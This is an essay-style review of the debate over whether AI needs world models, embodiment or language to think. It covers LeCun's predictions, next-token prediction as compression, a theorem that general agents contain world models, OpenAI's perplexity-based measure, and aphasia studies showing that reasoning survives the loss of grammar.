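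### What text was never supposed to teach

In his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of an object sitting on a table. Everyone knows that if you push the table, the object will move with it. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

By 2023, LLMs that had learned mainly from text answered the question correctly. The prediction failed because a text can contain a regularity without stating it. Few writers explain that things on a table move with the table, but many describe waiters carrying trays of glasses or ships carrying cargo. Learning the pattern helps a network predict such passages.

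LeCun gave Manyika an argument that would cover this case. Developers train models on experts' answers to common questions, he said, but the supply of possible questions is endless. A model that seemed smart may then fail on a basic point because nobody trained it on that version of the question. This is a reasonable warning about famous examples, and researchers can test it by inventing new ones. The trouble models had with block towers in early 2025 partly supports the warning. But LeCun predicted that models could not learn this kind of knowledge from text at all, and gaps in what they have learned are a much smaller limitation than that.

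LeCun's 2024 predictions about reasoning have held up less well. His lecture slides called LLMs "doomed" and no good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. In May of that year he told the Financial Times that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" (Slashdot, *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*). The o1 model's AIME score came about seven months later. LLMs now routinely use search engines and other tools, and have helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

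The slides gave a mathematical reason for pessimism. Suppose every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of error per token, is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that mistakes can't be corrected. The second assumption often fails for models that reason in writing, because they can find an arithmetic error and redo the step. World models have a similar problem, since small errors build up when a system predicts many steps ahead. LeCun's solution there is to have the machine observe its surroundings again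 and replan after each step, which is also a way of correcting mistakes.

By 2026, he was drawing the line at search instead. He told Manyika that a "pure" LLM doesn't search for answers. Systems that write many candidate solutions and use another network to pick the best one do search, but he no longer considers them pure LLMs, and he considers their search very primitive. He thinks a machine should search among abstract representations rather than strings of words. The distinction is real, but it narrows his prediction, much as the restriction to text-only training narrowed the one he made with Browning. The results of the systems that do search also suggest that searching through text, however primitive, achieves more than he expected.

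Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying in April that systems that manipulate language are "completely helpless" in the physical world, and that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions.

### Moravec's paradox

The idea that the physical world is especially hard for machines is much older than LLMs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at things people find difficult, such as chess, but struggled with things a small child does easily, such as picking up an object, which is now called Moravec's paradox. LeCun gives the examples of a ten-year-old learning to clear a dinner table in minutes and a seventeen-year-old learning to drive in about 20 hours.

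Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find sight effortless because evolution has refined it for so long, so how hard a task feels is a bad guide to how complicated it is. LeCun made a similar argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that whatever separates humans from other primates appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1 per cent of the genome, so it can't be very complicated. He joked that it was number 634 on the list of problems to solve, and that the basic physics of the world was number one.

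He also used the teenage driver to explain why a world model is useful. Someone driving beside a cliff knows, without trying it, what will happen if they turn the wheel towards the edge. A system that learned only by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out. The teenager's 20 hours come after many years of learning how objects move, so the comparison with a machine that starts from nothing isn't fair, but LeCun's point is that machines need something equivalent to those years.

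The paradox shows that a machine can excel at difficult intellectual work without being able to do simple physical tasks, but it doesn't show that physical abilities are the core of intelligence. An ability such as digestion can be old, complicated and hard to build without being what other abilities depend on. The lag in robotics may also have a simpler cause, since the internet is full of text but contains few records of what a hand feels as it grips a cup.

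The list of tasks that are hard for machines has changed too. For decades it included open-ended conversation. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) still gives socialising and recognising emotions as examples of the paradox, although GPT-4.5 had already done well in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

LeCun goes further and denies that human intelligence is general. He told Manyika that it consists of abilities that evolved because they were useful for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. If he is right, people don't have the general intelligence that the language-first view is meant to explain. But general intelligence doesn't have to mean being good at everything, and people who are bad at chess can still learn to play it.

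### Models without bodies and bodies without models

Moravec's examples involve robots, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to build robots without world models. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that a robot doesn't need a detailed internal picture of its surroundings, because it can look at the surroundings themselves. His robots had layers of simple behaviours. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. As Ma and Narayanan read him, intelligence requires only perception and action, and internal models merely make it more efficient.

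Brooks's approach suits a robot that can see everything it needs and react in time. It is less suitable when the robot can't see the relevant facts, such as whether a cup will break, or when a mistake would be serious. Tolman's rats also seem to have needed more than reactions to what was in front of them. Still, some animal behaviour may work roughly as Brooks described. Pezzulo and colleagues mention partly separate brain circuits for reaching, climbing and feeding, and compare them to the behaviour-based robots of Brooks's tradition.

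LeCun emphasizes world models and says much less about the body. In his 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that babies learn mostly by observation in their first months, since they can hardly act. Asked whether YouTube had enough raw data for a machine to learn to be a cat, he said he thought so. Pezzulo and colleagues put more emphasis on the body, and see passive learning from data chosen by someone else as one of the main ways current AI differs from animals.

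They differ less on the question of causes. When the interviewer pressed him, LeCun agreed that a system probably has to act to learn what its own actions cause. He said it might learn this by watching others, but he didn't know how to build a machine that could. He later told Manyika that eight-month-old babies in highchairs keep throwing their toys on the floor, which he interpreted as an experiment to find out whether everything falls. Throwing the toys lets babies test this without waiting for someone else to drop things.

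Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, physical or simulated. They define intelligence by motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, since LLMs predict text very well from statistical patterns alone, but that the other three do. An agent can't prefer one state to another unless something outside its symbols makes one of them better. It can't learn causes unless its actions have consistent effects, or learn from experience without feedback on how it did. But a digital environment can provide this grounding.

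Their example is a language model with tools and a memory, whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell small programs or fix other people's code, find out which work paid best, and do more of it. This agent would not need to know how a cup behaves in the hand, but it would need to predict what happens when it lowers a price or sends a client faulty code. By Pezzulo and colleagues' basic definition, that ability is a world model, with hidden states and actions that change them, even though the "world" consists of websites and customers.

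Motivation may be the hardest property to provide without a body. Pezzulo and colleagues think an organism's goals come from its need to stay alive, and that it can tell from hunger, cold and pain whether things are going well, without anyone having to define success. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a very difficult goal in a complicated environment, and that a hard enough digital goal could replace it. That seems right for an agent that only has to pursue goals, and they deliberately exclude the ability to set one's own goals from their definition of intelligence.

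Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends heavily on that definition. Someone who thinks intelligence includes getting a sofa through a doorway will not accept that physical intuition is optional. Ma and Narayanan also concede that the first artificial intelligence will probably come from embodied systems, because a rich enough digital environment would be hard to build. They concede too that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. Even their online worker needs a human partner to transfer the money and get the worker past websites that block bots.

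## The case that predicting text requires a model of the world

The online worker that Ma and Narayanan imagine would learn how its world works by acting in it and seeing what happens. Supporters of the prediction view think a network can learn much of this beforehand, just by predicting what people have written. If they are right, a network that models language well enough must also model the world, so nobody has to choose between the two, though a lot depends on what "well enough" means.

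### The last page of a detective story

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in talks and interviews in early 2023. He argued that a network can't predict text really well without learning something about the world that produced it, even if it seems to learn only which words tend to follow which. People wrote the text, and what they wrote depended on what had happened to them, what they believed and what they wanted.

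His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot and plenty of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the murderer, and the network has to predict the name. It could guess by counting how often each character has appeared, but to be reliably right, it would have to work out who did it. That means keeping track of where everyone was, noticing that someone lied about a train, and understanding why a disinherited nephew might want his uncle dead.

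A model can learn similar lessons on a smaller scale from ordinary sentences. Completing "He squeezed the porcelain cup and it ..." means predicting the result of an action. Completing "The cup was fragile, so he ..." means predicting an action that suits the situation, and completing "The cup was in pieces because he ..." means inferring what action led to the result. Roboticists often train separate networks for these three tasks. Zhu points out that next-token prediction can train all three at once, with the task at each point depending on what the text has already mentioned and what comes next.

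### Prediction and compression

Anyone who can predict a text can also compress it, which means storing it in less space. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the connection in 1948. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. Before each token, both run the model and get the same probabilities. The sender then has to transmit only enough to pick out the token that actually came next, and can use short codes for tokens the model expected and long codes for surprises. The ideal length of each code is:

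Bits for a token = −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

If the novel has four suspects and the model gives each a probability of 25 per cent, the murderer's name takes 2 bits to encode. If the model has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 90 per cent, the name takes about 0.15 bits. Adding up the bits for every token gives the length of the compressed book. Training an LLM reduces this sum, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

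Compression can favour a model of whatever produced the data. A hundred years of hourly tide heights at one harbour is a list of almost 900,000 numbers. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which Craik used as an example, could reproduce most of that list from a few settings, because it added up rhythms caused by the movements of the Sun and Moon. Solomonoff induction, a theory by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, describes an ideal predictor that considers every program that would reproduce the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the GPT-4.5 team uses this theory to explain why predicting text works. On their account, a network that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it.

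However, no real network searches through every program. Training proceeds by small adjustments and may reach a less elegant one. Modest compression is also weak evidence of a world model. A ZIP program shrinks English text considerably by exploiting repeated strings of letters, without any model of what the text describes.

The detective's last sentence also counts for very little in a network's score. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and the network's loss averages 2 bits per token, the total loss is 200,000 bits. Solving the murder reduces that total by less than 2 bits, or under a thousandth of one per cent, so a network could predict the book almost as well without solving it. It might also predict the name correctly without solving the murder, since crime writers like to make the least suspicious character guilty, and people discuss the endings of famous novels online.

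Sutskever's argument still holds despite this objection, because keeping track of who knows what also helps to predict a huge number of other passages. But the argument shows only that learning to predict text pushes a system towards modelling the world, without guaranteeing that it will. The push will be strong for facts that help to predict many sentences and weak for facts that rarely affect what people write.

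### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more precise claim in *General agents contain world models*, though it concerns agents that pursue goals rather than text. They were responding to Brooks's idea that a robot can observe the world directly instead of using a model. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and an action.

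Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see exactly which one it is in.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made up of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and goals that offer alternatives. The number of steps in the longest alternative is the goal's depth, *n*.
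- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The number δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall short of a perfect agent's. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent has to succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

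From these assumptions, they show that an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate every transition probability. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *p̂*, the error satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The limit on the error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. The possible error may be large compared with a very small *p*, so an agent can be quite competent without an accurate estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

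### A hundred tries at a cup

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model, which works like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot tries to grip a cup. The cup stays in its hand with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise falls onto a cushion, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The observer asks the robot to try the grip 100 times and make it hold either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Before it starts, the robot has to press one of two buttons to commit to one of these results.

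| *r* | Chance that the grip holds at most *r* times | Chance that it holds more than *r* times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% |
| 65 | 16% | 84% |
| 69 | 45% | 55% |
| 70 | 54% | 46% |
| 75 | 89% | 11% |
| 80 | 99% | 1% |

A perfect robot chooses "more than *r*" up to *r* = 69 and switches to "at most *r*" at 70. The observer divides 70 by the 100 tries and gets 0.7, the true probability. The observer needs only the robot's choice of button, so the robot doesn't have to carry out any of the grips. The observer can repeat the procedure for other states, actions and results until the model is complete.

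The estimate is less exact for a less capable robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch anywhere from 68 to 72, so the estimate would be off by at most 0.02. The general formula gives a looser bound. One hundred tries count as a depth of 201, because pressing the button is one step and each try adds two more. For *p* = 0.7, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.046 for a perfect robot, and about 0.065 if δ is 0.5.

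Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the theorem's assumptions, so it now covers agents that choose partly at random and environments that the agent can't fully observe. An agent that randomises still has to learn how its environment works, although an observer gets a less accurate estimate from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

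### What follows from the theorem

In a well-known forerunner of the theorem, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues think the 1970 proof established much less than its reputation suggests. It showed that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, and it counted that set of responses as a model. By that definition, a heater left on all winter would be a model of the house if leaving it on were the best policy. Richens and colleagues recover actual probabilities, which is a much better reason to speak of a model.

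They also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. If the robot just has to hold the cup with its next move, it only needs to know which grip is most likely to work, not how likely that is, so nobody could work out the 0.7 from its choices.

Predicting one token at a time does not make LLMs exempt. The exemption is for agents that choose actions to reach immediate goals, while a language model outputs a set of probabilities. The theorem does not apply directly to a model that only predicts text, because such a model has no goals to succeed or fail at. The theorem becomes relevant when developers turn the model into an agent that can, for example, find and repair a fault in a large program. If the agent can reliably reach many such goals, and its environment is close enough to what the theorem assumes, it must have learned how that environment responds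 to its actions.

But the theorem doesn't show whether the agent learned this from text, from later practice with real programs, or from both. A supporter of the world-model-first view can therefore accept the whole proof. Richens and colleagues think the proof strengthens the case for building explicit world models, as LeCun wants, because a general agent can't avoid learning one.

Here, "contain" means only that an observer could extract the probabilities from the agent. A gigantic table listing the best first move for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that proving the information is there doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which leaves out much of ordinary life. A broken cup can't become whole again, so the robot's cup had to land on a cushion to meet this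 assumption.

Some developers now train language models directly on world modelling. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using more than 10 million records of interactions with computer environments. The model predicts what a terminal will print after a command, and it writes out the next phone screen as a web page after a tap. This is the world-modelling objective with the states and actions written as text. In the team's own tests, the model predicted such results better than leading general-purpose models. Training on these predictions first also made the team's agents better at carrying out tasks.

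The project shows that a language model can be a world model in the full sense, at least for environments that are already mostly text. It doesn't show that ordinary text is enough, because the team had to add records of actions and their results. If the leading models had already learned all of this from web text, the extra training should have made little difference.

### A dictionary and an octopus

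Many critics think that predicting symbols, however well, can't give them meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese characters and never to the things they refer to.

Harnad's solution was to connect some basic words to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. Language therefore has a large role once a few words have meaning, and Harnad and proponents of the prediction view disagree about whether a system needs to connect those first words to the senses.

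The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

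The octopus manages small talk easily. When the remaining islander describes a new design for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get away with general praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They concluded that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

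Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current LLMs give sensible advice and can adapt it if the islander has rope but no sticks, so the story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what systems that learn from text could do. The octopus had only heard two people chatting, while an LLM has learned from many accounts of bears, tools and emergencies.

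The argument about meaning is harder to settle, because someone can still say that an LLM's advice refers to nothing and that only the reader connects "bear" to the animal. But if a system can give good advice about bears in any situation anyone describes, this kind of meaning has no effect on what it can do. The objection then has little relevance to intelligence as the ability to solve problems, although it may matter for other reasons.

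Ma and Narayanan think prediction needs no grounding, so they don't count LLMs' success at predicting text as evidence that LLMs are grounded. They also hold that a program that only manipulates symbols can't generalise beyond its training unless it can act and receive feedback. The achievements of recent models don't clearly contradict this claim, because most of these models were also trained on tasks that gave such feedback.

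### Fridges and apples

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, offers another explanation of how an LLM could predict text without a world model. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he suggests that LLMs may instead have learned extremely complicated rules about symbols.

"The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A system without that knowledge could also reject it by using a separate grammatical category for each noun and a rule that allows apples in fridges but not the reverse. It would need an enormous number of such rules. Spiegel thinks a network could learn them from enough text, but that this wouldn't amount to understanding fridges or apples.

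Spiegel argues that training on prediction keeps only what helps predict the next token, so if a network can do this with something easier to learn than a world model, it probably will. He adds that many physical problems, such as sweeping a floor, can't be reduced to symbols, unlike Othello, which two people can play with pen and paper.

A model of the world can be a compressed way to store the patterns in text. With 10,000 nouns, about 100 million ordered pairs could fill the blanks in "The ... is in the ...", and hardly any of them will appear in the training text. Instead of learning a separate rule for each pair, a network could learn the rough size of the thing each noun names, which takes only 10,000 numbers, along with which things can hold others. That would cover most of the pairs, including ones nobody has written down. In this case the crude model of the world is simpler than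 the list of rules, so it may also be easier to learn.

This reply works best for regularities that apply very widely. If a few shortcuts cover nearly all the examples in the training text, a network may never learn the underlying principle, and it will then fail on unusual cases. Researchers can find out whether a network has learned the principle or only the shortcuts only by looking inside it or testing it on cases that the shortcuts get wrong.

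The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Spiegel reserves the term for something that can predict the next state of the physical world from its history, and says that LLMs plainly don't run physics simulations. Knowing the rough sizes of fridges and apples doesn't meet that standard, but it is still knowledge about the world, and a system could use it to work out what to pack first in a removal van as well as to choose the next word.

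### Thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers questioned a premise that many of these critics share, that thinking requires senses. He argued that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses. It could reason about logic and mathematics, and perhaps about its own existence. About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Avicenna similarly argued that a person created floating in a void, with no sensations, would still know that they existed.

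If a pure thinker is possible, we can't infer merely from an LLM's lack of senses that it doesn't think or understand. Chalmers removed one common reason for saying that LLMs can't think, but he didn't claim to have shown that they do.

Chalmers's argument is most convincing for subjects like arithmetic, where it is hard to say what seeing or touching would add. It is less convincing for physical objects like cups, since a being could think about numbers without knowing what "fragile" means. A critic could therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion and limit Harnad's problem to words for things we normally know through the senses. That would be a substantial gain for the prediction view, but it would leave out much of what Pezzulo and colleagues mean by a world model.

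### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI models be measured by how well they predict text. He wanted developers to agree on limits for their models' capabilities, and they needed a shared measure to do so. He wrote that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data.

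Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the model's loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. OpenAI measured this loss on some of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports the figures in the table. The last column assumes the usual conventions of natural logarithms and an average per token.

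| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look small, but they apply to every token, and they got larger in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's most striking results in mathematics also came in 2026. This is what one would expect if better prediction leads to greater intelligence, though models also improved in other ways during that time.

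The earlier years fit the theory less well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was the model that got a perfect score on the AIME, the mathematics contest in Tenenbaum's example. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, above all training it to reason.

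Pachocki could reply that this later training only harnesses what the base model had already learned. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because any new ability can be described afterwards as one the base model already had. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Such reasoning often lets a model solve hard problems it would otherwise fail, so perplexity fails to measure at least one important ability of current models.

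The figures may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and if the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. The line could then be flat even though the models had improved. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph came from how OpenAI took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted to testing the models on only a small amount of text.

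gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the sudden improvement has a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training, gw argued, and then released the benefits of two years' research almost at once. That would explain the bend in the line without any change in the relation between prediction and intelligence. Other measures of capability show no such bend. In early December, METR researchers suggested a possible reason, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. If so, a model could get much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at long tasks.

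Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he wrote that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so the limit would miss whatever they gain there. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses at least half of what matters for this reason. He adds that scores vary with a model's training data and the way it divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

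Kaplan and Mowshowitz are discussing how to regulate AI, and both could accept that predicting text teaches a network a lot about the world. But if perplexity leaves out that much, the prediction view can't explain the abilities of current models by itself. These models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, such as running a program it has written, and learns from the result. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI's test text was its own code. A model that predicts this code very well has probably learned a lot about how programs behave, but it may not have learned anything new about physical objects such as cups.

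## Whether people and animals can think without language

If people think in language, those who lose it should also lose much of their ability to think. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia who have lost most of their words and grammar but keep other abilities. The MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues reviewed such studies alongside brain scans of healthy adults, and concluded that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

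### Arithmetic without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia, identified as S.A., S.O. and P.R. The men could match most single words to pictures, but they had lost their grammar. When they read "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and one of a lion killing a man, they did no better than guessing.

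Arithmetic also has rules about order and grouping. Subtracting 13 from 59 gives a different result from subtracting 59 from 13, much as swapping the man and the lion in a sentence changes who dies. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men got most problems of both kinds right, and none of them made the left-to-right mistake more than four times in 64 problems.

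| Test (maximum score) | Score from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Writing the names of pictured things (60) | – | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding written sentences like the one about the lion (100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (20) | – | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Division (20) | – | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in either order (40) | – | 40 | 35 | 37 |
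| Problems with brackets (64) | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O. had to give larger and larger numbers below 3, he wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, and kept going. A speaker can extend a sentence in a similar way, as in "the man who is wearing a hat, which is red", but none of the three could do that any more.

S.O., at least, was probably not calculating with number words in his head, because he wrote the correct word for a quantity only 14 per cent of the time but always wrote the correct digits. The men weren't just reciting multiplication tables from school either. S.A. got all 36 problems right in the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which children don't normally learn by heart, although they took him over four times as long as the easiest tables.

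Many people with aphasia do worse than this. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* estimates that a high proportion may have substantial trouble with numbers. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) reports that the worst trouble usually occurs with global aphasia, the most severe kind. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but was very poor at multiplication and division. But a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that arithmetic requires language, because that claim is about everyone.

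False-belief tasks test whether a person can keep someone else's belief separate from the facts. In a typical task, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and then somebody moves them to a shelf. The person has to predict that Anna will look in the drawer. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, gave such tasks to a patient called PH. PH had great difficulty with grammar, including the embedded clauses people use to report beliefs, as in "Anna thinks that the keys are in the drawer". PH's answers were still almost perfect, and PH could also work out what one person thinks another believes.

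### How researchers find the language network

One drawback of evidence from brain damage is that the brain may reorganise itself afterwards. *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises this possibility for people with aphasia who can still calculate. Scans of healthy adults avoid this problem. Most scanning studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity.

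The language network is a set of connected brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond when people understand or produce language. Many earlier studies averaged brain scans across a group. These areas are in slightly different places in different people, right next to areas with other functions, so averaging can make language and reasoning seem to use the same tissue.

Researchers therefore now begin by locating the network in each person. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021), people in a scanner read sentences, such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", and equally long strings of nonsense, such as "bizby acworrily midaral". Both require reading, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. Within each of six regions where the network usually lies,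 the researchers select the tenth of the tissue where the response to sentences most clearly exceeds the response to nonsense. They then measure how strongly that tissue responds during a different task.

Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language network is largely inactive while people do mathematics or logic, hold information in mind, read computer code or think about what others believe. The result for code is especially informative because programs, like sentences, combine symbols according to strict rules. Code and mathematics instead engage the multiple demand network, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Thinking about other people's beliefs engages the theory of mind network.

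At least one nonverbal task does engage the language network. Ivanova and colleagues showed 21 adults drawings of plausible events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and implausible ones, such as a criminal arresting a police officer. The network responded clearly while people judged the drawings, though less than it did to sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they list judgements about events among the tasks that leave the network largely inactive.

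Ivanova and colleagues then gave the drawings to S.A. and P.R., two of the men from the arithmetic study. Both men were very poor at matching sentences to the drawings, but they judged whether the events were plausible almost as well as healthy people. Perhaps healthy people describe a picture to themselves out of habit, even when they don't need to. A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but it takes evidence from brain damage to show whether the task depends on that area.

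### Logic in the scanner and at the bedside

Logic is a harder test for Fedorenko's view, because people usually state logical arguments in words such as "if", "not" and "therefore". Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, at least 17 of whom did each of three tasks:

- In the first, people saw lists of numbers change and had to work out the rule. If 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2, 1 and 8, 6 becomes 6, 8, the rule is to reverse the list. In the comparison condition, the researchers told them the rule and they only had to apply it.
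- In the second, people judged short arguments. An easy one starts from "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", adds that the block is large, and concludes that it isn't yellow. A harder one adds instead that the block is yellow, and concludes that it isn't large.
- In the third, people looked at four patterns of shapes and picked the odd one out. Some sets required reasoning, while in others the answer was obvious at a glance.

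The table gives the extra response in the language network when the task became harder, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The first row is the comparison researchers use to find the network.

| Comparison | Extra response |
|---|---|
| Sentences and nonsense words | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.26 |
| Harder and easier arguments | −0.04 |
| Harder and easier patterns | 0.15 |

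The results for arguments and patterns could easily be due to chance. The effect of finding a rule was probably real but small.

In the second task, the network responded strongly to all the arguments, as expected, since people had to read them. Comparing hard and easy arguments shows that harder logic doesn't increase the network's response, but if both kinds needed the same step in language, that step would cancel out in the comparison. fMRI is also slow, and Kean and colleagues admit that it could miss a brief contribution from language.

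Two men with severe aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, could not reliably tell who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In written tests, S.A. still solved 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither result differed significantly from those of healthy people their age. In a standard test of finding the missing piece of a pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

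S.A. has contributed to three of these studies over more than twenty years, so they are less independent than they look. If his brain is unusual in some way, all three results share the same flaw. Kean and colleagues explain that such severe aphasia is rare, and that milder cases would be weaker evidence because those patients might be reasoning with the language they had left. The results from G.S., S.O. and PH do give some independent support.

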